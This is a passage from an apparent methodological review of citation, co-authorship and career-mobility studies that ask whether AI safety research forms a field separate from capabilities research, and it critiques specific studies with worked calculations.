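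The word "cosine" can also refer to a formula that compares two papers' entire lists of co-citation counts with all other papers. Zhou and Leydesdorff (2015), in *The Normalization of Occurrence and Co-occurrence Matrices in Bibliometrics*, warn that this second formula normalises the data twice and overstates similarity. They recommend the simple formula above, which they call the Ochiai coefficient.

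Association strength seems the better default when a small literature is mapped beside a large one, but it is unreliable for papers with few citations. If a paper's only citation comes from a paper that also cites the RLHF paper, its association strength with the RLHF paper is 1 / (40 × 1) = 0.025, which is higher than the score of the safety paper with eight shared citations. Many safety papers are too new to have more than a few citations, so association strength could make them look closely linked on almost no evidence. Most map makers therefore set a minimum number of citations, though this causes other problems.

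#### How the resolution setting decides the answer

Clustering algorithms look for groups with more links inside them than chance would give. A standard score for this is modularity, which Waltman, van Eck and Noyons (2010), in *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks*, write in a form equivalent to

Q = (1 / 2m) × Σ (c_ij − γ × c_i × c_j / 2m)

The sum runs over all pairs of papers in the same cluster. Here c_i is the number of links paper i has, m is the number of links in the network, and c_i × c_j / 2m is roughly the number of links expected by chance between i and j. The resolution parameter γ (gamma) is 1 in ordinary modularity. Their own method also weights each pair, so each pair adds its ratio of observed to expected links, minus γ.

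In the unweighted version, merging two clusters raises Q only if the number of links between them is greater than

γ × (link ends in one cluster × link ends in the other) / (all link ends).

A made-up citation network has 10,000 links and therefore 20,000 link ends. Interpretability papers account for 800 of the ends and adversarial robustness papers for another 800, with 50 links between the two groups. Language modelling papers account for 4,000 ends and have 120 links to each of these safety groups.

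By chance, we would expect 800 × 800 / 20,000 = 32 links between the two safety groups. There are 50, so the algorithm merges the groups if γ is below 50/32, or about 1.56. We would expect 1,600 × 4,000 / 20,000 = 320 links between safety as a whole and language modelling. There are only 240, so those merge if γ is below 240/320, or 0.75. The same citations therefore produce different maps depending on γ. With γ at 0.5, there is no safety cluster, because all the safety papers are in the language modelling cluster. With γ at 1 there is one safety cluster, and with γ at 2 there are two.

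The data don't determine a correct value of γ. Waltman and colleagues tried several values on a map of information science and chose 2 because it gave a satisfactory level of detail. That is a reasonable way to make a readable map, but it can't establish whether a field exists. Reporting the full range of γ over which safety papers stay together in one cluster, here 0.75 to 1.56, and comparing it with the range for other specialties would be more informative.

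The size of the database also matters. If the same papers and links were part of a network ten times as large, chance would give only 32 links between safety and language modelling. The actual 240 would be far above that, and at γ = 1 the safety cluster would vanish. Network scientists call this the resolution limit of modularity, because small clusters can disappear in large networks. Raising γ brings them back. Maps of all science are therefore poor evidence that a small field isn't separate, unless they use a high γ.

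The clustering is also partly random. CSET's current map, which ETO publishes, uses the Leiden algorithm, which generates many random groupings and keeps the one with the highest modularity. ETO warns that different runs will often put the same document in different clusters, and it screens out some documents to reduce the problem.

The last step is labelling, which people mostly do by reading the titles in a cluster and deciding what they have in common. An algorithm can find a group of densely linked papers, but a person has to decide that the group is about safety.

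### Testing the method on known fields

The first citation map of all the natural sciences shows what separate fields look like. *Mapping the Structure of Science* describes how Small and Griffith took the Science Citation Index for the first quarter of 1972 and kept the 1,832 documents cited at least ten times. Of the roughly 1.7 million possible pairs of these documents, only 20,414 (1.2%) were ever cited together. They then linked documents that were cited together at least three times and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gave 44 clusters of three or more documents.

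Small and Griffith found that nuclear physics (41 documents) and particle physics (32) formed separate clusters at a threshold of three co-citations. When they lowered the threshold to one, the clusters joined, mostly through work on scattering. Even fields generally regarded as distinct have some links, so finding links between safety and capabilities papers would prove very little. The useful measure is how strong those links are compared with the links between other neighbouring fields.

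Biomedicine was harder to divide. At the same threshold, 801 of the 1,310 documents in clusters fell into a single biomedical cluster. Small and Griffith traced this to 29 papers on laboratory methods, such as protein measurement, that researchers in otherwise unrelated specialties all cited. When they removed those papers and clustered the rest at a threshold of four, they got 74 clusters.

Safety and capabilities researchers both cite the papers that introduced the standard network designs, training algorithms and open models. These shared citations could easily link the two areas in a citation map even if they had no problems in common. Removing these papers is a sensible check, but someone who thinks safety research is just machine learning would object that the shared methods are evidence for that view, and that removing them presupposes the fields are separate. A study should therefore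 publish the map both with and without these papers.

The 1972 map also shows how a citation threshold can mislead. Computer science had weak links to biomedicine, chemistry and parts of physics, but none to mathematics, because mathematicians cite sparingly and few of their papers had reached the threshold of ten citations. A similar threshold today would remove most recent safety papers and keep the famous ones, which are probably the ones that capabilities researchers also cite.

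Finding safety research in several citation clusters doesn't show that it isn't a field, because a recognised subfield can also span several clusters. Earlier studies had established that information science has two halves, one on how people seek and retrieve information and the other, informetrics, on measuring literature and citations. Waltman and colleagues mapped the field's 1,242 most cited publications from 1999 to 2008, using co-citation and coupling links together. The two halves appeared on opposite sides of the map, as expected, but the clustering produced 25 clusters, ranging from two publications to 123, and eight of them covered informetrics alone.

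The cut-offs used for these maps can't be reused for AI. A threshold of three co-citations suited three months of the 1972 index, but for full years Small used eleven in one study and seven in another. Citation habits have also changed since then, and machine learning grows much faster than physics did. Calibration has to use pairs of fields from the same years and database as the AI papers, with the same settings.

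Judging whether the citation distance between two literatures is large or small requires other pairs for comparison. Suitable pairs would include some that researchers agree are separate, such as speech recognition and computer vision, and some that they agree are not, such as two random halves of the computer vision literature. If safety were as weakly linked to its nearest neighbour in machine learning as speech is to vision, that would be good evidence that it is a separate literature. Links nearly as strong as those between the two halves of vision would be good evidence that it is not.

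Klavans and Boyack found that disciplines defined by journals were far less accurate than topics defined by citations, so sorting papers by venue should not replace citation analysis.

### CSET's map of safety research

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used CSET's Map of Science, which grouped publications by their citation links. It defines AI safety as technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems. It covers three parts of that research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective.

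They began with a list of keywords for each area, leaving out terms such as "distributional shift" that are common across machine learning. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

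| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Understanding neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from networks | 1,483 | 79% |
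| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of about ten percentage points. The main text and the appendix give different figures for two of the reward-learning clusters, and for one the gap is large. The eight clusters hold roughly 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers, depending on which figures are right.

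Robustness was the most cohesive area, mainly because so much of it concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. Reward learning fitted least well, as the citations in its papers of that period placed them closer to robotics than to other safety research. All three of its clusters belonged to research on interaction between people and robots, and much of the work had aims such as making robots respond better to individual users. The most cited paper there was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations.

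A ninth cluster had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, of which about 41% seemed relevant to safety, but too few of them were AI papers for it to qualify for the main list. Its most cited works included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems* tried to turn worries about AI risk into technical problems, yet it was grouped with books about AI risk, while most of the technical work was in other clusters. This suggests that in 2021 the people who discussed AI safety under that name and the people who did much of the relevant engineering still drew on different literatures.

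Toner and Acharya also compared safety with AI research as a whole, but only by size. Nearly 2,000 clusters were mostly AI papers, with over 1.9 million papers in total, so the eight safety clusters made up less than 1%. Toner and Acharya did not report how many citations ran between the safety clusters and the rest of machine learning. The study therefore shows that some safety topics are dense enough to form their own clusters, but not how isolated those clusters are.

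Toner and Acharya's study also could not show how much safety research is mixed in with other work, because it kept only clusters where safety papers were common. The discarded clusters show some of this mixing. One, on language processing, had 548 papers, about 16% of them relevant to interpretability, and Toner and Acharya found it hard to separate studying how models represent language from building better models. Another covered training models whose internal features match real-world concepts, which makes the models easier to interpret but is often done for other reasons. The five discarded clusters held perhaps 530 relevant interpretability papers, compared with about 4,200 in the two that were kept. Toner and Acharya expected more to be scattered across other clusters, such as those on ordinary reinforcement learning.

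The data come from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021, before most of today's research on aligning language models was published. The eight clusters no longer exist in the same form. ETO's later list of notable safety clusters included themes such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias because ETO defines safety more broadly.

The current map would also be harder to use for this purpose. ETO builds its nearly 92,000 clusters from both citations and the similarity of titles and abstracts, so if safety papers form a cluster, it may be because they use the same words. ETO's AI safety filter accepts any cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles are about safety, a much lower threshold than Toner and Acharya's 40%. ETO does calculate the strength of the connection between every pair of clusters, which is close to what is needed to compare safety and capabilities research,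 but licensing restrictions keep the underlying data private.

### Cross-citation ratios

A simpler test than clustering divides the share of safety papers' references that go to other safety papers by safety's share of the literature. If safety is 8% of the literature, close to the 8.3% that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reported for 2026, and 40% of safety papers' references go to other safety papers, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.08 = 5. Safety researchers would then cite safety work five times as often as if they chose references at random, but 60% of their references would still go outside the field. Both figures are correct, so the same data can support either side of the debate.

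The ratio is a poor way to compare fields of different sizes because its maximum falls as a field's share of the literature grows. A group with 8% of the literature can reach at most 1 / 0.08 = 12.5, while the other 92% can reach only about 1.09, even if neither ever cites the other. A larger specialty that makes up 30% of the literature and sends 60% of its references to itself would have a ratio of only 2, compared with 5 for safety, so it would look much less inward-looking. The chance-corrected measure used earlier for co-authorship reverses the order, giving (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43 for the larger specialty and (0.40 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.35 for safety. Comparing safety with specialties of about the same size is more reliable.

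The 8% baseline is also doubtful because papers from 2026 mostly cite earlier papers, and safety was a smaller part of the literature then. The conference tracker labelled 1,329 of the 43,815 papers accepted from 2019 to 2025 as safety, or 3.0%. Dividing the 40% by that share gives a ratio of about 13 instead of 5, and dividing it by the 2025 share from *Whose Safety?* gives about 6. Comparing a fast-growing field's references with its current share of papers makes the field look less inward-looking than it is.

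Researchers can compare the citation links between safety and capabilities papers with a null model, made by shuffling the references among papers many times while keeping each paper's number of references, its number of citations, and the years of both. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) made a similar comparison for countries, using international collaboration and citation links in AI research, and found that the United States and China had long diverged in both. Doing the same for safety and capabilities would be fairly easy once every paper had a label.

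One advantage of citations over co-authorship is that they have a direction. In the example, 60% of references in safety papers go to the other 92% of the literature, about 0.65 times what chance would give. If only 2% of references in capabilities papers went to safety papers, which make up 8% of the literature, the ratio would be 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. Safety would then be a specialty that draws on mainstream research but is rarely cited by it. A ratio near 1 would mean that capabilities researchers cite safety work about as readily as anything else, although it would not show what they took from it. A few famous papers could produce either result, so the calculation needs repeating without the most cited safety papers.

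### What a direct comparison would need

Existing studies each lack part of what is needed to compare citations in safety and capabilities research. Toner and Acharya used citations but studied safety alone. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship and compared safety with ethics. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers. Its writers seriously considered citation analysis but gave it up because they could not find a convincing way to weight citations by age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and because they thought the meaning of a citation was too ambiguous. They have also considered comparing safety with capabilities research, other areas of computer science, and blockchain design, but haven't yet done so.

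Older papers have had more time to collect citations, but this problem is manageable. Bibliographic coupling avoids it by comparing papers' reference lists, and a null model that keeps publication years fixed corrects for much of the remaining age effect. It can also be unclear whether a citation signals agreement or criticism. This matters less than it may seem, because even a critical citation shows that the authors know the other literature and think it worth answering.

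Informal writing is a bigger difficulty because most citation databases cover forum posts badly, if at all. When a safety paper cites ten forum posts and ten machine learning papers, the database may record only the machine learning papers, and the safety paper will seem to belong entirely to mainstream machine learning. A study would have to extract the missing references from the papers themselves, and at least report how many there were.

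The study would also need labels that do not come from citations and that let a paper count as both safety and capabilities research.

Most importantly, a citation study should compare safety research with individual clusters of capabilities research, not with all of it combined. Vision, speech, robotics and language modelling form many clusters of their own, so almost any specialty will look separate from the average of the others. A better test is whether the parts of safety research are closer to one another than to their nearest neighbours outside it. Interpretability of language models, for example, might share more references with alignment training and work on deception, or with ordinary language modelling. Toner and Acharya's clusters suggest that in 2021 reward learning was closer to robotics than to other safety work. Since then, both reward learning and interpretability have turned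 largely to language models, which could have drawn them towards each other, towards mainstream language research, or both. Measuring how many references papers in these areas share, for each year since 2021, would show which happened.

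## Co-authorship networks

If safety researchers write papers mostly with one another, they form a community of their own, whatever other work they know and cite. The two main co-authorship studies of AI safety are one by Roytburg and Miller and *What holds AI safety together*, which covers 200 papers. Neither has a capabilities group for comparison, so they don't settle whether the safety community is separate from capabilities research.

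### Building the network

A program reads each paper's author list and links every pair of people on it. It is hard to tell which names belong to the same person. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built two versions of each network for physics, biomedicine and computer science, using papers from 1995 to 1999. One version identified people by surname and first initial, which merges different people. The other used all initials, which splits people who sign their papers inconsistently. Merged names can be a serious problem. A "T. Suzuki" seemed to have written 1,697 biomedical papers in five years, about one a day. If a safety researcher and a computer vision researcher share a name, the network will show one person who works in both areas.

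Links can also have weights. For a paper with n authors, Newman gives each pair a weight of 1/(n − 1), as if researchers divided their time equally among their co-authors, and adds up these weights over all the papers the pair wrote together. If two people wrote three papers together, one with two authors, one with three and one with four, their link has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. A paper with 101 authors adds 1 to the total weight of each author's links, the same as a paper with two.

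The study of 200 papers weights each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper, and attributes this formula to Newman. Each author of a 101-author paper therefore gains 100 × 1/10 = 10, compared with 1 without the square root and 100 with no weighting. Very large papers still have far more influence than small ones. Roytburg and Miller weight links by the number of papers two people wrote together and do not adjust for team size.

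### Groups, bridges and distances

Homophily is the tendency of researchers to write with members of their own group. Roytburg and Miller measure it by the share of links that stay within a group. The assortativity coefficient is that share corrected for chance, as described earlier, so 0 is the level expected by chance.

*On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) shows that, despite this correction, the coefficient shrinks towards zero as a minority gets smaller, even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose two researchers from the same group are four times as likely to write together as two from different groups. The coefficient is 0.60 if the groups are equal in size, but 0.19 if safety researchers are only 6% of the total.

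Karimi and Oliveira propose an adjusted coefficient that first divides the links between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' sizes. It gives 0.60 in both cases. In a network of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 6% were women, and the adjustment raised the coefficient for gender from 0.04 to about 0.15.

Betweenness centrality measures how much a network relies on one person as a connector. It counts how many of the shortest paths between pairs of other people pass through that person, and if two paths are equally short, each counts as half. The path length between two people is the number of links on the shortest path between them. To find it, a program starts with one researcher, marks that person's co-authors as one step away, marks their co-authors who are not yet marked as two steps away, and continues until it has reached everyone it can.

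Paths between authors are short in almost any co-authorship network. Newman had 26 co-authors, who had written with another 623 people. In a physics archive with about 53,000 authors, the average distance between connected authors was 5.9 steps. A short path between safety and capabilities researchers would therefore be poor evidence that they belong to one community.

Researchers also normally connect to most of the network through a few co-authors, a pattern Newman calls funnelling. On average, 64% of a physicist's shortest paths to others in the network ran through one co-author, and another 17% ran through a second.

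### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from four general AI conferences, five language-processing venues, and three venues devoted to ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, excluding the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. A keyword search narrowed the set to 11,831 papers, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, narrowed it further to 6,442 papers with 20,690 authors.

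Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but 0.925 is exactly 111/120, so it seems to be the plain agreement rate, and the true kappa would be lower.

Roytburg and Miller then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Of these, 1,233 had only safety keywords in their papers and 1,003 had only ethics keywords. The other 2,328, or 51%, had both and counted as mixed.

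The overall share of links within a group, 83.1%, is higher than the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). The three percentages have different denominators, and they are consistent if, for every 100 links between the groups, there were 277 links between safety researchers and 214 between ethics researchers.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) | 83.1% |
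| Safety | 277 / (277 + 100) | 73.5% |
| Ethics | 214 / (214 + 100) | 68.2% |

The 100 links between the groups count once in the overall figure but in full in both group figures, so the overall figure is higher than either group's. If we count link ends instead, about 85% of safety researchers' collaborations and about 81% of ethics researchers' are within their own group, and the overall figure falls between the two.

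By these numbers, safety researchers account for about 55% of link ends, so about 51% of links would join researchers in the same group if pairing were random. The assortativity coefficient is then about 0.66, which is high. For comparison, Newman found 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 study in San Francisco.

#### What the mixed authors do to the result

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which is impossible under their own definitions. A paper co-written by someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once, so every link between the groups must involve a mixed author. They probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side had more keyword matches, although they don't explain this step.

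The number of mixed authors also suggests that the two groups overlap a good deal. About 45% of the papers were purely safety, 46% purely ethics and 9% mixed. If authors with two papers each had drawn them at random from this collection, about 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. The actual share of 51% is not far below that. Some authors probably count as mixed only because of a stray keyword in an abstract, since ordinary words like "testing" and "validation" count as safety terms and "transparency" as an ethics term.

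As noted earlier, the same papers supply both the links and the labels, and a simple example shows the size of this problem. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author takes the label that most of their papers have. Two people who share one paper will then have the same label 62.5% of the time, because that paper counts towards both labels. With shuffled labels, the expected share would be 50%. The extra 12.5 points would look like a preference for one's own group, even though nobody in the example has one. The effect shrinks as authors write more papers and is too small to explain all of the 83.1%, but it means 0.66 is probably too high.

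Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they shared an author. In this network, 71.2% of links joined papers in the same group, but only 46.5% of the links that touched a safety paper led to another safety paper. The rest came from people who had written papers in both groups. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of bridging authors, which is plausible because a person with ten papers creates 45 links, while a person with two creates only one. Removing the 400 best-connected papers raised the share of safety papers' links that led to other safety papers to 62.0%.

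#### Few bridges, but few in any network

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers to see who connects the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

The null models weaken that conclusion. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. The same people would therefore connect almost any two groups chosen at random from this network. The division between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points for the top 1%, a statistically significant but small difference. Rewiring the links gave a lower figure of 38.3%, so the network as a whole is more centralised than each author's number of links would imply, but this is not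 specific to safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection extremely fragile, because the top 1%'s share of the paths fell to 0.0% when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the same happened in both null models, probably because the people in the top 1% were among the 100. After the removal, the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths, compared with 77.5% under shuffled labels.

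Their last test counts how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise the 16.9% at five steps because it is lower than the 21.5% that random labels would give. But at that distance, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers. The two groups are clearly separate only at three steps. At seven, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

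The expected 21.5% may also be the wrong benchmark. If the shuffle had involved only the 1,233 safety and 1,003 ethics authors, the expected share would be the average over all pairs of them, which is about 18.5% according to the table. Because 21.5% is higher, the shuffle probably also labeled mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore shorter paths. In that case, less than two points of the 4.6-point gap come from the division between the fields.

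Roytburg and Miller have good evidence that safety and ethics researchers choose different immediate co-authors, but weak evidence that the two groups are separate in the wider network.

#### A template for the missing comparison

All of these figures measure how separate safety is from ethics, not from capabilities. The filters removed almost 96,000 papers, most of which were ordinary AI research, so someone with two safety papers and thirty papers on training larger models would count as a pure safety researcher.

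Those discarded papers are close to what a comparison with capabilities research needs. The proceedings version of the study, published in July 2026, links to its code and filtered data, so others could adapt the method. They could label researchers by their papers from odd years and count co-authorship links only in even years, so that no paper is used for both. They would also need Karimi and Oliveira's adjustment, because safety researchers would be a small minority next to capabilities researchers, whereas Roytburg and Miller's groups were roughly equal in size.

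### The authors of 200 safety papers

*What holds AI safety together*, a 2026 post by social science PhD students, studies 200 papers that people in the field regard as its canon. The students started with landmark papers from 2015 to 2025, searched for more on forums and prominent researchers' Google Scholar pages, and compared the result with four expert reading lists. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

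Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. Academic and company authors form distinct clusters within it, and many of the people who connect the network have had more than one affiliation.

The researchers also built a network of institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, it adds ln(1 + *a* × *b*) to the link between them. A paper with ten authors adds about 3.3 if they are split evenly between the two institutions, and about 2.3 if nine are from one. The largest connected component contains 95.6% of institutions. Elite universities are the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower in centrality, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the companies work mostly among themselves.

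The assortativity coefficient for type of institution was 0.087, so universities, companies and non-profits co-authored papers with institutions of their own type only slightly more often than chance would predict. The writers conclude that safety looks more like a trading zone than a unified field, with institutions exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. The trading partners here are different types of institution within safety research, unlike in the possible trading zone between safety and capabilities research discussed earlier.

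The coefficient of 0.087 only weakly supports that reading. A coefficient can be near zero despite strong preferences if some types of institution are rare, or if one type prefers its own kind while another prefers outsiders. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) gives five small networks that all have a coefficient of zero but very different mixing patterns. Even a true value near zero would fit the simpler explanation that safety researchers are one community whose members have different employers. In Galison's account, trading partners can disagree about what the exchanged goods mean, and author lists contain no evidence of such disagreement.

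#### Objections and replies

Commenters on the post questioned the choice of papers. One thought 200 was quite small and suggested adding papers from fellowship programmes, which pair new safety researchers with mentors from other institutions. One programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and the commenter expected the additions to bring the total to between 400 and 500. The writers agreed that a larger and less selective corpus would be an important check and said they planned to try one. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field.

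Another commenter, josh l, argued that the sample reflects what a few forums and experts treat as canon, and pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers. Anna Thieser, one of the post's writers, replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinion and asked which people or institutions would balance this one. Her reply is fair for a study of the canon, but then the results don't represent safety research as a whole.

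The fellowships could also explain why universities look so central. A fellow may do the work at a non-profit, with a mentor from a company, but list a graduate school on the paper. The writers accepted that this could distort the results and promised to check how common it is.

A third commenter wanted to see the same maps for capabilities research. Thieser replied that capabilities research would make a richer comparison than a more distant field, but a less independent test of whether the mixture of institutions in safety is unusual. But judging whether safety is separate from capabilities requires this comparison.

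### Why large teams connect almost everyone

Papers with many authors almost automatically produce one large component, so the finding that over 95% of authors are in one component is not strong evidence of a close community. A paper joins all of its authors to one another, so one person with another paper in the corpus can connect the whole team to someone else. Suppose each author has a 10% chance of having another paper. A two-author paper then has a 19% chance of a connection (1 − 0.9²), a nine-author paper 61%, and a thirty-author paper 96%. The 200 safety papers have about nine distinct authors for every paper, and the average author list is longer than that because some people appear on more than one paper.

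Connections between papers quickly add up to one large component. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* gives the standard formula for a network with random links,

S = 1 − e^(−zS)

where z is the average number of links per node and S is the share of nodes in the largest component. A large component appears once z exceeds 1, and at z = 3 it already holds about 94% of nodes. Treat the 200 papers as nodes and shared authors as links. An average of three links per paper requires 300 links, which 300 people with two papers each could supply. Even if the other 1,515 authors, or 83%, had only one paper each, about 94% of the papers would be connected. The share of authors would probably be higher still, because the papers left out would tend to have small teams.

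The search for other papers by prominent researchers makes this even more likely, because it brings the same names into the corpus repeatedly, and each repeated name connects two teams.

The share of authors in the largest component varies widely across other fields. In Newman's data, it was 89% in high-energy physics, where papers averaged nine authors, and 71% in high-energy theory, where they averaged two. Biomedicine reached 93% with fewer than four authors per paper, so team size is not the only factor. In transport research, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) found a share of 67.4% among 41,551 authors. *Networks of the Future* (Zhou and Karaman, 2025) found only 19% in research on teams of people and AI systems. Its corpus, built by keyword search, had 966 papers after cleaning and about three times as many distinct authors.

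Weighting the links doesn't help, because a weak link still connects two people. A better test would be to shuffle the names among the 200 papers while keeping each paper's team size and each person's number of papers. If the shuffled networks also had about 95% of authors in one component, the real figure would not be evidence of how close the safety community is. Adding capabilities papers would probably also produce one giant component containing both kinds of researcher, even if the two groups rarely wrote together.

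## Movement of researchers between safety and capabilities work

Following careers over time can reveal connections that a co-authorship network misses, because people may regularly move between two groups that never write papers together. No published study seems to have counted moves between safety and capabilities research. The available evidence comes from surveys of training programmes and from affiliations on safety papers. Studies of physicists show how to count such moves.

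Researchers can change employer without changing topic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of safety-minded staff leaving for Anthropic or new ventures, and these people may well stay in safety. Others change topic within the same company, for example by transferring from its alignment team to the team training its next model.

### Changes of topic

To track changes of topic, researchers split the publication record into time windows, label each author by topic in each window, and count how many authors switch from each label to each of the others. The table of these counts is called a transition matrix.

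Labeling authors by their papers in short time windows creates false moves. If an author always writes equal numbers of safety and capabilities papers, and each window contains one of them at random, the author's label will change half the time even though their interests haven't changed. Long windows can hide real moves. Roytburg and Miller gave each author a single score for 2020 to 2025, so someone who left ethics for safety in 2023 looks the same as someone who worked on both throughout.

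Labels should also allow for people who work in several fields. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) assigns physicists to every subfield where their share of papers is significantly higher than the average physicist's. Stephen Hawking had 124 papers in the data, including 95 in general physics, 77 in astrophysics and 23 in particle physics, with many in more than one subfield. He counts as a general physicist and an astrophysicist, but not as a particle physicist.

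A count of moves doesn't show how far researchers moved. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, note that moving from statistics to machine learning is a much smaller step than moving from acoustics to lasers. They measure frequency by the share of a scientist's papers that enter an area absent from the previous five papers, and distance by how closely the old and new topics are linked in the literature. If work is labelled only as safety or capabilities, a small step from attacking image classifiers to improving them counts the same as a complete change of subject.

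Errors in identifying authors distort counts of moves between safety and capabilities work, as they do co-authorship networks. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a "Xiaohong Chen" record in the OpenAlex database with 19,030 publications, which probably combines several people. Merging two people's records can create false moves, and splitting one person's record can hide a real one.

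### Changes of employer

Employment records show moves more directly, but the definition of a move varies. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares professors' employers in consecutive years and counts a move only if no employer appears in both years. It found 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors, while another 208,168 professors did not move. Under this rule, a professor who takes a part-time job at an AI company but keeps the university post does not count as having moved.

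*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) labels jobs rather than people, so a worker can hold an AI job one year and a different kind of job the next. It counts moves between companies with different ultimate owners and dates each move by the year the new job began. If used to study safety researchers, this method would miss transfers between teams at the same company, which may be the most common route between safety and capabilities work.

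An employer's name is also a poor guide to what someone works on. Ren and colleagues criticize "safety by association", which is treating work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. A study that labels people by their team would record a change of topic when someone joins a safety team but keeps doing the same work.

### Reading a transition matrix

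In an invented example, 100 authors work on safety and 2,000 on capabilities in the first window. In the second window, 60 of the safety authors still work on safety and 40 have moved to capabilities, while 40 capabilities authors have moved to safety.

| First window | Safety in second window | Capabilities in second window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Capabilities | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
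| Total | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

Forty capabilities authors moved to safety research. They made up only 2% of capabilities authors but 40% of later safety authors. The first percentage suggests that the fields are almost separate, while the second suggests that safety is open to capabilities researchers. A study that reports only one of these percentages can therefore support either side of the debate, depending on which it reports.

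Net flow is even less informative. Here, 40 people moved each way, so net flow is zero even though safety replaced 40% of its authors. Li and colleagues report a net flow of 241 from computer vision to general AI, but the total number of people who moved could be 300 or 3,000. *Quantifying the Diaspora of Knowledge in the Last Century* (2016) avoids this problem by mapping the authors who enter each topic separately from those who leave it.

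If authors' second labels were unrelated to their first, only about five of the 100 safety authors would still be in safety by chance (100 × 100 / 2,100). In the matrix, 60 are, more than twelve times as many, even though the field exchanges many people with capabilities.

People who start or stop publishing don't appear in the matrix. If 300 new authors began their careers in safety during the second window, counting them would lower the share of safety authors who came from capabilities from 40% to 10%. If 25 of the 40 people who left safety joined companies that publish nothing, only 15 departures would be recorded, and safety would seem to keep 80% of its authors (60 of 75) instead of 60%. This second error is likely, since AI companies keep much of their capabilities research secret.

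Small labelling errors can also inflate the number of moves. If a classifier wrongly labels 2% of the 2,000 capabilities authors as safety in the second window, it creates 40 false moves, as many as the real moves in the example. Researchers can reduce the problem by requiring at least two papers per label and by checking the apparent movers by hand, which is practical because there are few of them.

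### How much movement is normal

Battiston and colleagues studied 135,877 physicists who had at least five classified papers between 1985 and 2015. They divided physics into nine subfields and found that 63% of the physicists were active in two or more. Of those in condensed matter physics, 42% worked only in that subfield, compared with under 1% of those in interdisciplinary physics. Researchers tended to move between particle and nuclear physics, and from both into astrophysics.

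A field can draw most of its members from elsewhere and still be a distinct field. About 19,000 of the physicists worked in the category that covers astrophysics, astronomy and geophysics at some point in their careers, but only about 4,000, or 3% of all the physicists, published first in it. So at least three quarters of those who worked in it started in another subfield. An inflow of 40% into safety would be much smaller, although the physics figure covers whole careers and the example covers only two windows.

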